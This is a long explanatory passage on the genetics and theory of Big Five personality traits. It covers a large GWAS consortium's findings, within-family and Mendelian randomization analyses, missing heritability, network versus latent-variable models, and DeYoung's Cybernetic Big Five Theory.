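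The indices work much less well for people of other ancestries. In an American study of older adults, the average correlation was about 0.17 for people with European-like genomes and about 0.05 for people with African-like genomes. About 95% of the people in the GWAS had European-like genomes. The blocks of neighbouring variants differ between populations, so a SNP that is a good marker in one may be a poor marker in another.

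### Raters and age groups

A GWAS of self-reports might find genes that affect how people see themselves rather than their personality. In Estonia, the team compared a GWAS of 73,983 people's descriptions of themselves with one based on other people's descriptions of 20,269 participants (both figures are from the preprint). The genetic correlation between the two averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean that the variants had the same relative effects in both, so most of the genetic signal is not about self-image. The correlation was lowest for conscientiousness, at 0.68. Some of the variants associated with describing oneself as conscientious apparently have less effect on whether other people give the same description.

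Across three age groups (up to 25, 25 to 64, and 65 and over), the average genetic correlation was 0.80, but for neuroticism it was only 0.33 between the young and the old. One of Nature's referees called this "quite striking" and objected that even 0.80 shows a fair amount of difference. The team changed its wording to "highly consistent but not identical". The low figure for neuroticism doesn't necessarily contradict Briley and Tucker-Drob's finding that genetic influences hardly change after 30. The twin studies followed the same people over time, whereas the consortium compared people born decades apart, for whom the same genes may have had different consequences.

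Estimates differed more between individual cohorts. Genetic correlations between pairs of cohorts averaged about 0.7 for most traits but only 0.45 for agreeableness, according to the replies that Nature published. Combining cohorts into larger groups gave higher correlations. Still, a pooled GWAS of agreeableness may average measures of somewhat different things.

### Comparisons within families

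An ordinary GWAS compares unrelated people, whose genes may be correlated with their surroundings. This can happen because of ancestry, or because parents both pass on variants and provide a home. If variants that make parents anxious also lead them to raise their children anxiously, the variants will predict anxiety in the children even if they have no effect in the children's own bodies. Assortative mating can also inflate estimates by bringing together variants with similar effects.

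Comparing siblings avoids confounding by ancestry and home environment. For each gene, a child receives one of a parent's two copies at random. If one sister gets more of the variants associated with extraversion than the other, different ancestors or a different home can't be the reason. So if the polygenic index predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, confounding must be small.

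The team tested this with fraternal twins in Britain and the Netherlands. The table shows how strong the prediction was in each comparison, on a scale roughly like a correlation.

| Trait | Between people in general | Between fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.173 | 0.201 |
| Agreeableness | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.169 | 0.150 |
| Neuroticism | 0.169 | 0.141 |
| Openness | 0.196 | 0.173 |

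On average, prediction within twin pairs was 96% as strong as prediction in general (100.9% in the preprint). For years of education, the figure is only about 60%.

Researchers in Iceland studied 34,506 people with at least one parent in the data, separating the variants that parents had passed on from those they hadn't. A variant that a parent didn't pass on can't act inside the child, so if it predicts the child's personality, it must do so through the home or reflect some other confounding. According to the preprint, the variants that parents had passed on accounted for an average of 96.2% of the prediction for personality traits, compared with 75.1% for education. The remainder was significant only for conscientiousness, at about 8%.

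The team also ran a full GWAS within families, with up to 50,725 people. Its results had an average genetic correlation of 0.86 with those of the ordinary GWAS. The correlation was clearly below 1 for agreeableness (0.79) and neuroticism (0.75), so some confounding may remain for these traits. In cohorts that took part in both analyses, the heritability of openness fell from 19.4% to 13.4%, although most of the drop came from the Estonian data. A referee pointed out that these samples could rule out large confounding better than small confounding. The team agreed and wrote that such effects are "negligible to small in magnitude".

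This result supports treating the DNA associations as causal, and it fits the finding from twin and adoption studies that a shared home does little to make siblings alike. Michel Nivard, a co-author, made a stronger claim in Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five personality*, saying the team had "basically" ruled out any simple social process by which parents directly influence their children's personality. The Icelandic test doesn't show this, because it can detect only parental influence that correlates with the parents' polygenic indices, and each index explains at most a few percent of the differences between people. It would miss the effect of a father's unemployment, or of a parenting style that has little to do with the variants in those indices. Opposite effects could also cancel out. A referee suggested, for example, that growing up with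 neurotic parents might make some children calmer in reaction, which could hide confounding in the other direction.

Within-family comparisons also don't show that genes act independently of experience. In Jencks's imaginary country, where red-haired children are barred from school, a red-haired girl would be illiterate while her brown-haired brother learned to read. Researchers comparing siblings would link the hair gene to illiteracy, and the family home would not have confounded the result. Geneticists would call this effect "direct" because it starts from the child's own DNA, but it depends entirely on her exclusion from school. If genes for good looks made children more extraverted because adults smiled at them more, that effect would also count as direct.

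The consortium's own results suggest how such routes might begin. In an American study of young adults, people whose indices predicted higher agreeableness and conscientiousness seemed better groomed to their interviewers. One of Nature's referees asked whether the team really believed that genes "act directly on whether another human sees me as well-groomed". In reply, the team added an explanation in which genes influence traits and behaviour, which in turn affect the surroundings people seek out and how others respond to them.

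In Britain, people with a higher index for openness had more often moved to cosmopolitan areas by the age of 50, and people with a higher index for conscientiousness had more often moved to affluent suburbs. Life in those places may then affect their personalities. Five-Factor Theory rules out that effect, though it allows for personality to influence where people move. A within-family GWAS can't show whether places affect personality.

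### Mendelian randomization

If conscientious people are less likely to smoke, conscientiousness may keep them from smoking, or something else, such as their parents' income, may affect both. An experimenter would test this by making a random half of the participants more conscientious, but nobody knows how to do that. Mendelian randomization uses inheritance in place of random assignment. Each child inherits a random selection of each parent's genetic variants, so inheriting the variants that raise conscientiousness is a little like being assigned to a treatment group. If conscientiousness reduces smoking, people with more of those variants should smoke less.

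For one variant, the estimate is a ratio:

effect of trait on outcome = effect of variant on outcome ÷ effect of variant on trait

Suppose a variant raises conscientiousness by 0.010 standard deviations and lowers body mass index by 0.001 standard deviations. The implied effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in conscientiousness on body mass index is −0.001 ÷ 0.010, or −0.1 standard deviations. Researchers combine the ratios from many variants and check whether they agree.

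The method assumes that the variants are associated with the trait, that they aren't associated with confounders such as ancestry or the family home, and that they affect the outcome only through the trait. The consortium's sample supports the first assumption and its family analyses make the second fairly credible, but the third is a serious problem because many of the thousands of variants will affect several things at once. A variant that makes nicotine less pleasant, for instance, might reduce smoking directly and also make a person look more self-disciplined.

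Schwaba and colleagues chose 13 outcomes that seemed most likely to meet the assumptions and used three estimation methods, each robust to a different kind of faulty variant. They accepted a result only if all three methods agreed on the direction and at least two gave a 95% interval that excluded zero. They did not separately correct for the number of tests. As a check, they confirmed that personality had no apparent effect on birth weight or number of siblings, which it could not affect.

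The preprint reported 33 plausible effects, 24 of which ran from a trait to an outcome. Conscientiousness seemed to lower body mass index and make people less likely to start smoking or spend time in hospital. Extraversion seemed to raise the risk of COVID-19 infection, and neuroticism seemed to reduce the chance of ageing in good health. Trait realists want this sort of evidence because a trait couldn't cause anything if the word for it only summarised past behaviour.

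But the method must assume, and can't show, that each trait is a single variable lying between the genes and the outcome. If "conscientiousness" is a label for several separate tendencies and only one of them, say resisting temptation, affects smoking, variants for that tendency would be associated with both the conscientiousness score and smoking. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that conscientiousness as a whole reduces smoking.

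Conscientiousness appeared to reduce how much education people get, which is hard to believe. In its replies, the team discusses two possible explanations: a bias in who joins genetic studies, or an overlap between the variants for conscientiousness and those for lower cognitive ability. If the second is right, the variants affect education other than through conscientiousness, which violates the third assumption. The more believable results may have the same fault.

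The other nine effects ran in the opposite direction, from outcomes to traits. Education, body mass index and taking up smoking all seemed to change several aspects of personality. Proponents of Five-Factor Theory could say that weight and nicotine act on the biological bases of traits, which the revised theory allows. Education is harder to explain. If schooling changes people's basic tendencies, then ordinary experience can change them, which the theory rules out. A proponent could reply that schooling changes only how people answer the questions, or that this third assumption fails here too. Either reply would be reasonable, but the same doubts would then apply to the 24 results supporting traits as causes.

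### The missing heritability

Twin studies attribute 40% to 50% of the differences in personality to genes, while the consortium attributes 4.8% to 9.3% to common variants. Geneticists call this kind of gap missing heritability. Brent Roberts, who did not take part in the study, told Live Science that for many traits the DNA estimates had grown as studies got larger, but personality had looked different "from the get-go".

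One of Nature's referees called the DNA estimates "disturbingly small" compared with those from twins and wanted the difference to be a theme of the whole paper. Without more discussion, the referee wrote, it was hard not to conclude that genes matter far less than researchers had thought.

The team added the comparison to the introduction and the discussion. It also began to call its estimates "moderate", because SNP heritability averages about 2% for the continuous measures in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. That average is a generous standard, and it doesn't explain the gap. The referee was nevertheless satisfied with the revision, and the team's reply includes some more informative evidence from siblings.

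Large genetic studies often use short questionnaires, and the consortium found higher heritability in cohorts with more reliable ones. It estimated heritability at 9.3% to 13.3% for questionnaires of typical reliability. The preprint's estimates for a hypothetical questionnaire with no error were 10.5% to 16.2%. But measurement error also lowers twin estimates, so correcting both would leave much of the gap between the DNA and twin estimates.

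Differences between cohorts also affect heritability estimates, because pooling captures only the genetic effects the cohorts share. In the preprint, estimating heritability in each cohort separately and averaging the results gave a range of 7.4% to 10.6%. The press release, Nature Asia's *Genetics* (2026), gives this range rather than the 4.8% to 9.3% in the published abstract.

**Non-additive effects.** Twin studies include non-additive effects, which depend on combinations of variants, but a standard GWAS misses them. Comparisons of parents and children also mostly miss them, and suggest that additive effects explain only about 27% of the variation in self-reported personality. If non-additive effects explain why that figure is lower than the twin estimate, they account for around half of the missing heritability. Common variants would still explain only about a fifth to a third of the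 additive share.

**Rare variants.** The consortium excluded SNPs whose less common letter made up under 1% of the copies in the population. Nivard told Live Science that very rare variants might influence personality in particular families. Such variants would make relatives more alike but would not show up in a GWAS of common variants.

Nivard also suggested that twins may rate their own personalities as similar for reasons unrelated to genes, which would inflate heritability estimates from twin studies. This probably happens to some extent, but the 2025 Estonian family study, which used no twins, still estimated heritability at about 40%.

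The sibling evidence in the team's reply bears on several of these explanations. Full siblings share half of their parents' genetic variants on average, but chance makes the figure vary from about 40% to 60%. If genes matter, siblings who share more should be more alike. For example, if a trait has an additive heritability of 48%, pairs who share 60% should correlate about 0.10 higher than pairs who share 40%, because 0.48 × 0.20 is 0.096. Siblings and their parents don't usually know how much DNA the siblings share, so special treatment is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison also includes the effects of rare variants, because siblings inherit them in the same stretches of DNA as common ones.

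In 2025, Markel and colleagues used this method to estimate heritability at 34% for well-being and 44% for willingness to take risks. Yengo and colleagues obtained 48% for a single question about whether people prefer to talk or listen. Schwaba and colleagues say that there are no other estimates of this kind yet for personality traits. None of the three is a full Big Five measure, and the method needs very large samples because the amount of DNA siblings share varies so little from pair to pair. Even so, the estimates are much closer to the twin figures than to the consortium's, so it is unlikely that most of the heritability found in twin studies is an artifact of their design.

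These sibling comparisons don't show how much of the gap comes from rare variants and how much from combinations of variants. Siblings who share 60% of their variants share about 36% of the effects that depend on a pair of variants (0.6 × 0.6), and siblings who share 40% share about 16%. The difference is 20 percentage points, the same as for additive effects, so the method counts both kinds equally. This may also explain how a trait can be 48% heritable by this method although siblings correlate at only about 0.15. Pairwise effects count fully toward the heritability estimate but add only a quarter of their size to the sibling correlation.

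Nivard expects some of the genetic influence to remain unexplained even after geneticists have mapped the rare variants. Rare variants would still be especially useful to Five-Factor Theory if any of them had large effects. A common variant that moves people by a third of a percentile is nearly impossible to trace from DNA to behaviour. If a rare variant made members of one family far more conscientious than other people, researchers could study what it does in their nerve cells and see whether it changed the whole trait or only some of the habits that go with it.

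## Whether one cause lies behind each trait

Nearly all the genetic evidence so far concerns total scores, and a total can be heritable without having a single cause. A decathlete's points total is probably heritable, since height, muscle and stamina are, but nobody thinks that one "decathlon tendency" drives all ten events. Similarly, an extraversion score adds up answers about parties, talking, energy and cheerfulness, and it would be heritable even if genes influenced each of these separately.

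Five-Factor Theory requires more than a heritable total, since it posits a separate biological source for each trait.

### Two explanations of the same correlations

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity included in a statistical model to explain why several measures correlate. Two thermometers in a room rise and fall together because both respond to the temperature. Similarly, in a latent-variable model, people who like parties also tend to like conversation because both depend on how extraverted they are. If extraversion fully explains the correlation, then liking parties and liking conversation should be unrelated among people with exactly the same level of extraversion, a condition statisticians call local independence.

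Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues propose in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium* that personality is instead a network of feelings, thoughts and behaviours that influence one another directly. For example, someone who likes people goes to parties, meets more people there, and comes to like parties more. "Extraversion" would then name the whole cluster, much as "flock" names a group of birds that keep together by responding to one another.

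A small example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to tell the two models apart. Let P be how much someone likes parties, L how much they like people and T how much they enjoy talking, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In the latent-variable model, all three depend on extraversion, F:

P = 0.71F + e_P

L = 0.71F + e_L

T = 0.71F + e_T

The e terms are unrelated to F and to one another, so any two characteristics correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.50.

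In the network model there is no F:

P = 0.2L + 0.2T + u_P

L = 0.2P + 0.2T + u_L

T = 0.2P + 0.2L + u_T

The u terms are separate outside influences, each with a variance of 0.72, and the equations describe where a person settles after the characteristics have acted on one another. Adding the three equations gives P + L + T = (u_P + u_L + u_T) ÷ 0.6, so the sum has a variance of 3 × 0.72 ÷ 0.36 = 6. If three characteristics each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at r, their sum has a variance of 3 + 6r. Setting this equal to 6 gives r = 0.50 again.

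A one-factor model would therefore fit the network data perfectly, with loadings of 0.71, although nothing in the system corresponds to the factor. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden point out that, in general, a latent-variable model will fit whenever the answers correlate in the right way, whatever process produced them.

The models do predict different results from an intervention. Suppose a new friend's excellent parties keep Ana's liking for parties one standard deviation higher than before. If the latent-variable model is right, her liking for people and for talking won't change, because the friend hasn't altered her extraversion. If the network model is right, each will settle 0.25 standard deviations higher (0.20 directly from the parties, and 0.05 because they also raise each other). Questionnaires that people fill in once can't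 show which happens. Researchers would have to follow people over time, and preferably change one characteristic themselves.

Genes can play a role in either model. In the network model, they could affect each characteristic separately, or make the links between characteristics stronger in some people than in others. All the twin and DNA findings are therefore compatible with the network model.

Denissen, Wood and Penke (2012) took a position in between in *Passing to the functionalists instead of passing them by*. They welcomed the network approach but argued that a realistic network must include organising parts such as needs and comparators. A comparator checks the current state against a goal, as a thermostat does. For example, someone who needs a lot of company might go to a party or ring a friend, and stop once she has had enough. But a need that drives both the party and the phone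 call is a common cause of both, so adding it to the network brings back part of the latent-variable model.

Some psychologists who think traits are causes agree with Cramer and colleagues that a statistical factor isn't a thing in the head. They look for a common cause for each trait in the nervous system, between the genes and the behaviour. Hilger and Markett (2021) write in *Personality network neuroscience* that it is not yet clear whether traits have specific and separable neural bases.

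### Between people and within a person

Borsboom and colleagues argue that a latent-variable model only makes sense if the latent variable is real. In the model, extraversion determines a person's answers to a questionnaire. If extraversion were just a summary of the answers, the answers would determine extraversion instead. Some research on the Big Five uses a related technique, principal component analysis, which only combines answers into weighted sums. Finding five components this way is not by itself a reason to call them causes.

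Even a real latent variable might exist only as a difference between people. Suppose that 70% of people at a certain level of extraversion say they like parties. Each of them might have a 70% chance of saying so on any given day, or 70% of them might always say yes and the other 30% always say no. In the second case, the 70% figure describes the group but isn't true of anyone in it. Asking each person only once would give the same results in both cases.

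Researchers often assume that the model has the same form within a person as between people, which is called local homogeneity. Borsboom and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow from the rest of the model and that nobody can test it, because that would require asking one person the same question many times and wiping her memory after each answer. They conclude that researchers can infer almost nothing about individuals from the standard model. It may support the claim that differences in extraversion cause differences in answers, but not the claim that Ana went to a party because of her extraversion.

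The pattern within a person can be the reverse of the pattern between people. People who spend more evenings out may generally want more company than people who stay at home. But after three parties in a row, even the most sociable of them may want an evening alone, so within that person more time out would go with less desire for company. An analysis that compared only people's averages would miss this.

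Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within each subject. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that this argument clarifies what causal claims in such models mean and what strong assumptions they require.

Weinberger's objection seems right about causes, though it doesn't strengthen the statistical evidence. An adult's height hardly changes, so measuring Ana every day for a year would reveal no "height factor" in what she can reach. Her height still explains why she can reach the top shelf, because she couldn't if she were shorter. Similarly, extraversion could affect what Ana does even if it never varies enough to show up in her diary. But we know how height works in a single body because we can see the arm and the shelf, whereas a model fitted to differences between people can't show how extraversion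 works in one person. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to include individual processes explicitly in their models.

That is a problem for Five-Factor Theory, which describes how a trait works in one person's life. The same five factors recur in 50 cultures, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the finding is also about differences between people.

### One genetic route or several

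Twin studies can test whether genes and experience affect a trait's indicators only through the trait itself. If they do, the ratio of genetic to environmental influence should be the same for every indicator, but it can differ if genes and experience affect each indicator separately.

The **common-pathway model** has a single tank. Genetic influences (A) and environmental influences (E) both affect the trait, and the trait affects each answer:

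x_j = λ_j(aA + eE) + influences specific to answer j

The **independent-pathway model** has separate pipes, so A and E reach each answer directly and in any proportion:

x_j = a_j A + e_j E + influences specific to answer j

Suppose the trait is 36% heritable, so that a is 0.6 and e is 0.8, and the loadings (λ) are 0.8 for liking parties and 0.4 for enjoying conversation. Under the common-pathway model, the genetic effects must then be 0.48 and 0.24, and the environmental effects 0.64 and 0.32. Both kinds of effect are twice as large for liking parties. Under this model, genes must account for the same share of the correlation between any two answers, here 36%. Researchers estimate these shares from the same comparisons across twins that they use to estimate genetic correlations.

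Observed correlations alone would not reveal that a trait lacks a single underlying cause. Two pairs of answers might each correlate at 0.30, with genes accounting for the whole correlation in one pair and half of it in the other. *Can Genetics Help Psychometrics?* (2013) uses simulations and data on anxiety and similar problems in children to show that it may be hard to determine how many dimensions a questionnaire has if genetic and environmental influences are organised differently. It proposes analysing genetic and environmental influences separately.

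Dutch researchers applied the test to the Big Five with 7,900 adult twins, including 2,805 complete pairs, who had answered a short form of the NEO inventory. Both the genetic and the environmental influences on the answers had a five-factor structure, but not the fixed proportions that the common-pathway model requires. So genes and experience can't affect the answers only through the five traits. Another twin study applied the same test to facets, the narrower components of each trait, such as orderliness within conscientiousness. For three of the Big Five, models in which common genetic and environmental influences acted directly on the facets fitted better than models in which they all acted through the broad trait.

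A defender of Five-Factor Theory can fairly object to the environmental half of the test, because twin models count biases in self-description as non-shared environment. Someone who thinks well of herself may exaggerate both her energy and her charm, and this bias affects her answers without acting through her extraversion. The proportions would then be wrong even if all the genetic influence acted through the trait. Repeating the analysis with ratings from several observers would help. The objection is weaker against the other evidence for direct genetic effects on narrow characteristics, which comes from answers to single questions.

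Even if the common-pathway model had passed, that wouldn't have shown that one cause exists, because a network whose parts are all equally heritable would pass too. The invented network above would pass if 40% of each outside influence were genetic. Genetic and environmental influences would travel through the same links, so genes would account for 40% of every correlation, just as if they acted through a single trait. The network would fail if, for example, genes influenced only how much people like people. Genes would then account for 44% of the correlation between liking people and liking parties, but only 11% of the correlation between liking parties and enjoying conversation. The test can therefore rule out a trait as the only route for genetic and environmental influences.

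Evidence from several countries has the same limit. In 2006, Yamagata and colleagues analysed genetic correlations between facets in twins from Canada, Germany and Japan and found five similar genetic factors in each country. This suggests that the genetic clustering isn't peculiar to one culture. But facets could cluster genetically because they share a source or because they influence one another as people grow up. Turkheimer's phenotypic null hypothesis predicts the same clusters without any distinct genetic source.

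### Genetic influence on single questions

René Mõttus and colleagues have studied what they call nuances, very narrow characteristics below the level of facets that a single question may capture. Two people could have the same scores for conscientiousness and orderliness, yet one always keeps a spotless desk while the other doesn't care about her desk but never loses a receipt.

Researchers subtract what the broader traits predict from each answer and study the remainder. Twin comparisons show that this remainder is partly heritable for many questions. Ratings by people who know the participants also show many of the same remainders, so the remainders don't just come from participants reading a question oddly.

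Genes therefore influence many narrow characteristics without going through the Big Five, though the Big Five may still have an influence of their own. Liking parties, for example, might depend on extraversion, on a facet such as sociability, and on something more specific, such as tolerance for noise, and genes might affect all three.

Nuances could be basic tendencies in Five-Factor Theory, as facets already are. But then there might be hundreds of basic tendencies, and the theory would need to explain what is special about the top five. If nuances were characteristic adaptations instead, the theory would need to explain how genes affect them without acting through any of the traits it has named.

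### Agreement between questionnaires

The Revived Genomics of Personality Consortium used DNA to test for a common factor. Its cohorts had used different questionnaires, so the team could compare each genetic variant's association with extraversion, for example, across questionnaires. In their preprint, Schwaba and colleagues report average genetic correlations between questionnaires of 0.97 for neuroticism, 0.93 for extraversion, 0.90 for conscientiousness, 0.82 for openness and 0.68 for agreeableness.

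They then used genomic structural equation modelling, which treats each questionnaire as an indicator of one underlying genetic factor and estimates a loading for each. If a variant acts through the factor, its effects on the questionnaires should be proportional to their loadings. For instance, a variant that raises the factor by 0.010 standard deviations should raise the score by 0.009 on a questionnaire with a loading of 0.9 and by 0.008 on one with a loading of 0.8. A variant that raises one score but not the others must be acting on something specific to that questionnaire.

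Only one region of the genome, associated with both higher extraversion and lower neuroticism, departed significantly from the expected proportions. This is good evidence that the associations mostly don't depend on one test's wording, which would otherwise be a serious concern in a study that pooled so many tests. Schwaba and colleagues conclude that genetic effects plausibly operate on factors common to all the questionnaires.

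Hardly any single variant showed a difference between the questionnaires, but when each effect is tiny, testing one variant at a time will miss most of the differences. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the variants match the model everywhere. The genetic correlation of 0.68 for agreeableness means that the questionnaires differ considerably in which variants matter. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the published paper also states that genetic associations are not identical across measurement instruments.

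Even perfect agreement between questionnaires wouldn't show how many causes a trait has, because the analysis compares total scores, and questionnaires for the same trait cover much the same things. Suppose four extraversion questionnaires each give equal weight to liking parties, liking people and enjoying conversation. A genetic variant that increases only liking for parties will raise the total on all four by the same amount, so it will pass the test as if it acted on extraversion as a whole.

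Comparing a variant's effects on separate questions would be more informative. In the invented example, a variant that acts on a common cause should affect the answers about parties, people and conversation equally. One that acts on liking for parties within the network should affect the three in the ratio 4:1:1, since part of its effect spreads through the links. One that affects only a nuance should change only the answer about parties. However, a real variant could act on both the common cause and a nuance, and so produce the same 4:1:1 ratio as the network. Geneticists would also need enormous samples to measure these ratios, since single variants barely shift even the total score.

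## Cybernetic Big Five Theory

If each broad trait does have a cause in the nervous system, a theory of personality should describe what that cause does. Five-Factor Theory does not, and the psychologist Colin DeYoung has made the fullest attempt to do so. *Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (DeYoung, 2014) explains traits as differences in the settings of the mechanisms that all people use to pursue goals.

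Psychologists had linked personality traits to the brain before DeYoung. In the 1960s Hans Eysenck, a German-born psychologist working in London, proposed that introverts have a more easily aroused cortex than extraverts. A noisy party would then push an introvert past a comfortable level of arousal, while an extravert might need the noise to reach it. Eysenck linked neuroticism to the limbic system, a group of deeper brain structures involved in emotion. Jeffrey Gray, a British psychologist, focused on reward and punishment rather than arousal. In his model, a behavioural approach system drives people towards rewards, and a behavioural inhibition system makes them stop when something may go wrong. Gray and Neil McNaughton revised the model in 2000 so that a separate fight-flight-freeze system responds to outright threats and the inhibition system handles conflicts between goals. DeYoung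 adopts much of this model and extends it to all five traits.

### The cycle of goal pursuit

Cybernetics is the study of systems that pursue goals, conscious or not, and regulate themselves by feedback. A thermostat is a simple example. Its goal is a set temperature, say 20°C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat turns on the heating if the reading is below the goal. As the room warms, the reading changes, and the thermostat compares it with the goal again.

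DeYoung describes human behaviour as a cycle with five stages. His own example is a hungry person who goes to the refrigerator:

1. **Goal activation.** One goal, finding something to eat, becomes strong enough to guide behaviour.
2. **Action selection.** The person decides to look in the refrigerator.
3. **Action.** She opens it.
4. **Outcome interpretation.** She sees nothing that she is willing to eat.
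5. **Goal comparison.** She is still hungry, so her situation doesn't match the goal. The cycle starts again with the same goal and another action, such as going to a restaurant, or she gives up the goal.

The stages overlap in practice. People keep interpreting the world while they act, and often choose the next action before they finish the current one. DeYoung still describes the stages as a cycle because people can rarely carry out more than one action at once.

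The cycle needs mechanisms for steps such as activating goals and comparing outcomes with them, and every healthy person has these mechanisms. It also needs a memory of particular goals, beliefs and ways of doing things, most of which come from experience. DeYoung attributes traits to the mechanisms and classifies the lasting contents of memory as characteristic adaptations.

### Traits as settings

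Suppose two thermostats of the same model have a goal of 20°C, but one turns the heating on at 19.8°C and the other waits until 18°C. The first will switch on much more often, and its owner may call it sensitive. The thermostats have the same parts but differ in a parameter, an adjustable value that affects how a mechanism works.

DeYoung thinks everyone has the same basic brain systems, such as those that respond to rewards, but that these systems respond more strongly in some people than in others. This gives him a different explanation of why the five factors recur across cultures. People everywhere vary along the same dimensions because they have the same systems, but both genes and experience can change how those systems respond. McCrae and Costa had argued that universal and fairly stable traits make sense only if experience can't affect them directly. If DeYoung is right, traits can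 be universal and fairly stable even if experience does affect them directly.

A trait doesn't depend on a single parameter. DeYoung uses a model with multiple causes and multiple indicators, which for extraversion looks like this:

F = γ_1 q_1 + γ_2 q_2 + … + γ_k q_k + d

x_j = λ_j F + e_j

Each q is a parameter of the brain's reward systems, and the matching γ is its weight. F is the person's overall sensitivity to reward, x_j is a narrower trait such as talkativeness, and λ_j is its loading. The terms d and e_j cover everything else. If q_1 has a weight of 0.3, raising q_1 by one unit raises F by 0.3. A narrow trait with a loading of 0.8 then rises by 0.24, and one with a loading of 0.5 rises by 0.15.

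This model fits the DNA evidence well, since thousands of variants could each slightly change one of many parameters. It conflicts with the twin studies in which genes and experience affected facets in proportions it doesn't allow, because it requires every cause to act through F. But DeYoung's full theory has more levels, and he expects traits at each level to have some genetic influences of their own.

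He also accepts part of the network view. For example, anxiety can disturb sleep, lost sleep causes fatigue, and fatigue may contribute to depression. But he doubts that such links could produce the same broad traits in every culture. Some brain systems also affect many functions. Serotonin affects sleep, appetite, attention and mood, so a difference in how it works could make many characteristics vary together without any of them causing the others.

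### From two metatraits to ten aspects

The Big Five correlate with one another, and DeYoung groups them under two broader "metatraits". Stability is what conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism have in common. It reflects how well a person keeps impulses from disrupting goals, beliefs and plans. Plasticity, which extraversion and openness share, is a tendency to explore and so create new goals, beliefs and plans.

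The two aren't opposites. An unstable person may drop a project whenever something upsets her, while a rigid person can't think of a new approach when the old one fails, and someone could have both problems. In a study of 400 everyday behaviours, Hirsh, DeYoung and Peterson found that people high in Stability did less of nearly everything the trait predicted, such as losing their temper or going without sleep. People high in Plasticity did more of nearly everything it predicted, including telling jokes and attending public lectures. (A joke counts as exploration because the teller can't be sure that anyone will laugh.)

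DeYoung hypothesizes that Stability depends mainly on the serotonin system and Plasticity mainly on the dopamine system. He connects these chemicals with the broadest traits because both affect many brain circuits. His University of Minnesota research page, *A Psychobiological Framework for Personality Psychology*, still presents both links as hypotheses.

Each of the Big Five also divides into two narrower traits, called aspects. The table gives the function DeYoung assigns to each trait and aspect, with the biology he proposes or considers most relevant.

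| Trait | Function | Aspects | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Pursuing rewards and exploring through action | Assertiveness (drive towards goals); Enthusiasm (enjoyment of reaching or imagining them) | Reward systems, with dopamine for drive and the brain's own opiates for enjoyment |
| Neuroticism | Defence against uncertainty, threat and punishment | Volatility (anger or panic that removes a threat); Withdrawal (holding back when unsure) | Gray's fight-flight-freeze and behavioural inhibition systems |
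| Openness/Intellect | Exploring through thought and perception | Intellect (finding logical and causal patterns); Openness (finding patterns in what one senses) | The default network, active when people imagine things; working memory for Intellect |
| Conscientiousness | Protecting distant or abstract goals from distraction | Industriousness (putting long-term goals first); Orderliness (following rules) | Prefrontal cortex, especially its upper outer part, and a network that redirects attention |
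| Agreeableness | Cooperating and fitting one's goals to other people's | Compassion (concern for others); Politeness (restraining aggression and rudeness) | Regions that process social information, and prefrontal control of emotion |

The entry for extraversion doesn't mention sociability, which most people associate with the word. DeYoung's explanation is that many human rewards are social. A strong response to rewards would make someone seek out parties, as well as promotions and excitement. He suggests that low extraversion is closer to detachment than to introversion, because a person who cares little about such rewards doesn't necessarily have a rich inner life.

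Drive and enjoyment are separable but tend to go together. Finishing the first chapter of a book is a pleasure in itself and also makes the finished book seem more attainable. People who enjoy such successes intensely will probably want the next one more.

Openness/Intellect is the only Big Five trait with a substantial link to IQ. DeYoung counts intelligence as part of the trait, whereas McCrae and Costa list it as a distinct basic tendency. DeYoung argues that motivation and ability are hard to separate in any trait, because people practise what they like and come to like what they do well.

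DeYoung considers conscientiousness perhaps the Big Five trait whose mechanisms are least understood. Chimpanzees are the only other species in which researchers have found a similar factor, which suggests that its mechanisms evolved fairly recently. Many animals must resist distraction, but very few need to follow arbitrary rules or work for something years away.

### One setback at two settings

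Suppose Ana, a bookkeeper, has sent her first accounts to a new client and expects a note of thanks. Instead, the client asks her to call about the figures.

DeYoung describes the effect of such a surprise as a rise in psychological entropy, meaning uncertainty about what is happening and what to do. Entropy comes from information theory, where its formula is:

H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + …)

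Each p is the probability of one possibility. H is near zero when one possibility is almost certain and highest when all are equally likely. DeYoung doesn't attach numbers to anyone's uncertainty, so the ones in this example are invented. Before the message, Ana was 97% sure that all was well and gave 1% each to a typing slip, a misunderstanding by the client and a serious mistake of her own, so H was 0.24 bits. Afterwards, she was sure that something was wrong and thought the three problems equally likely, which raised H by about 1.3 bits to 1.58.

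In DeYoung's account, neuroticism depends on the parameters that determine whether a rise in entropy triggers a defensive response. For example, the threshold for a response might be 2 bits when neuroticism is low and 1 bit when it is high.

At the low setting, Ana notices that the client isn't satisfied but doesn't respond defensively. Her goal is still to satisfy him, so she chooses another action and calls him. He has misread a column, and her explanation resolves the issue.

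At the high setting, the same message crosses the threshold. She may snap at a colleague, which would be active defence and a sign of Volatility. Or she may freeze, because ringing the client could save the contract but could also confirm that she made a serious mistake. The conflict slows her down. She becomes more alert to danger, rereads the client's earlier messages and finds one that now seems curt. She wants to avoid bad news but has no particular alternative in mind, so she tidies her desk. If she concludes that she has already lost the client, she stops trying. DeYoung uses this difference to distinguish anxiety, in which the goal still seems attainable, from depression, in which it doesn't.

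Ana has the same mechanisms, goal and information in both versions. If the client had simply thanked her, she would probably have acted the same way at either setting, so an observer would have learned nothing about her neuroticism. A large enough shock, such as losing her job, would cross both thresholds. She would then have to replace some of her goals and plans, and Plasticity would matter more.

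A single threshold is a simplification, because Volatility and Withdrawal presumably depend on different parameters, and other traits also affect behavior. If Ana is very industrious, her concern for the contract may lead her to call even while she feels anxious.

### The trait and its mechanism

DeYoung defines traits as "probabilistic descriptions of relatively stable patterns of emotion, motivation, cognition, and behavior". These patterns are responses to broad kinds of stimuli that have always existed in human cultures, such as rewards, threats and other people.

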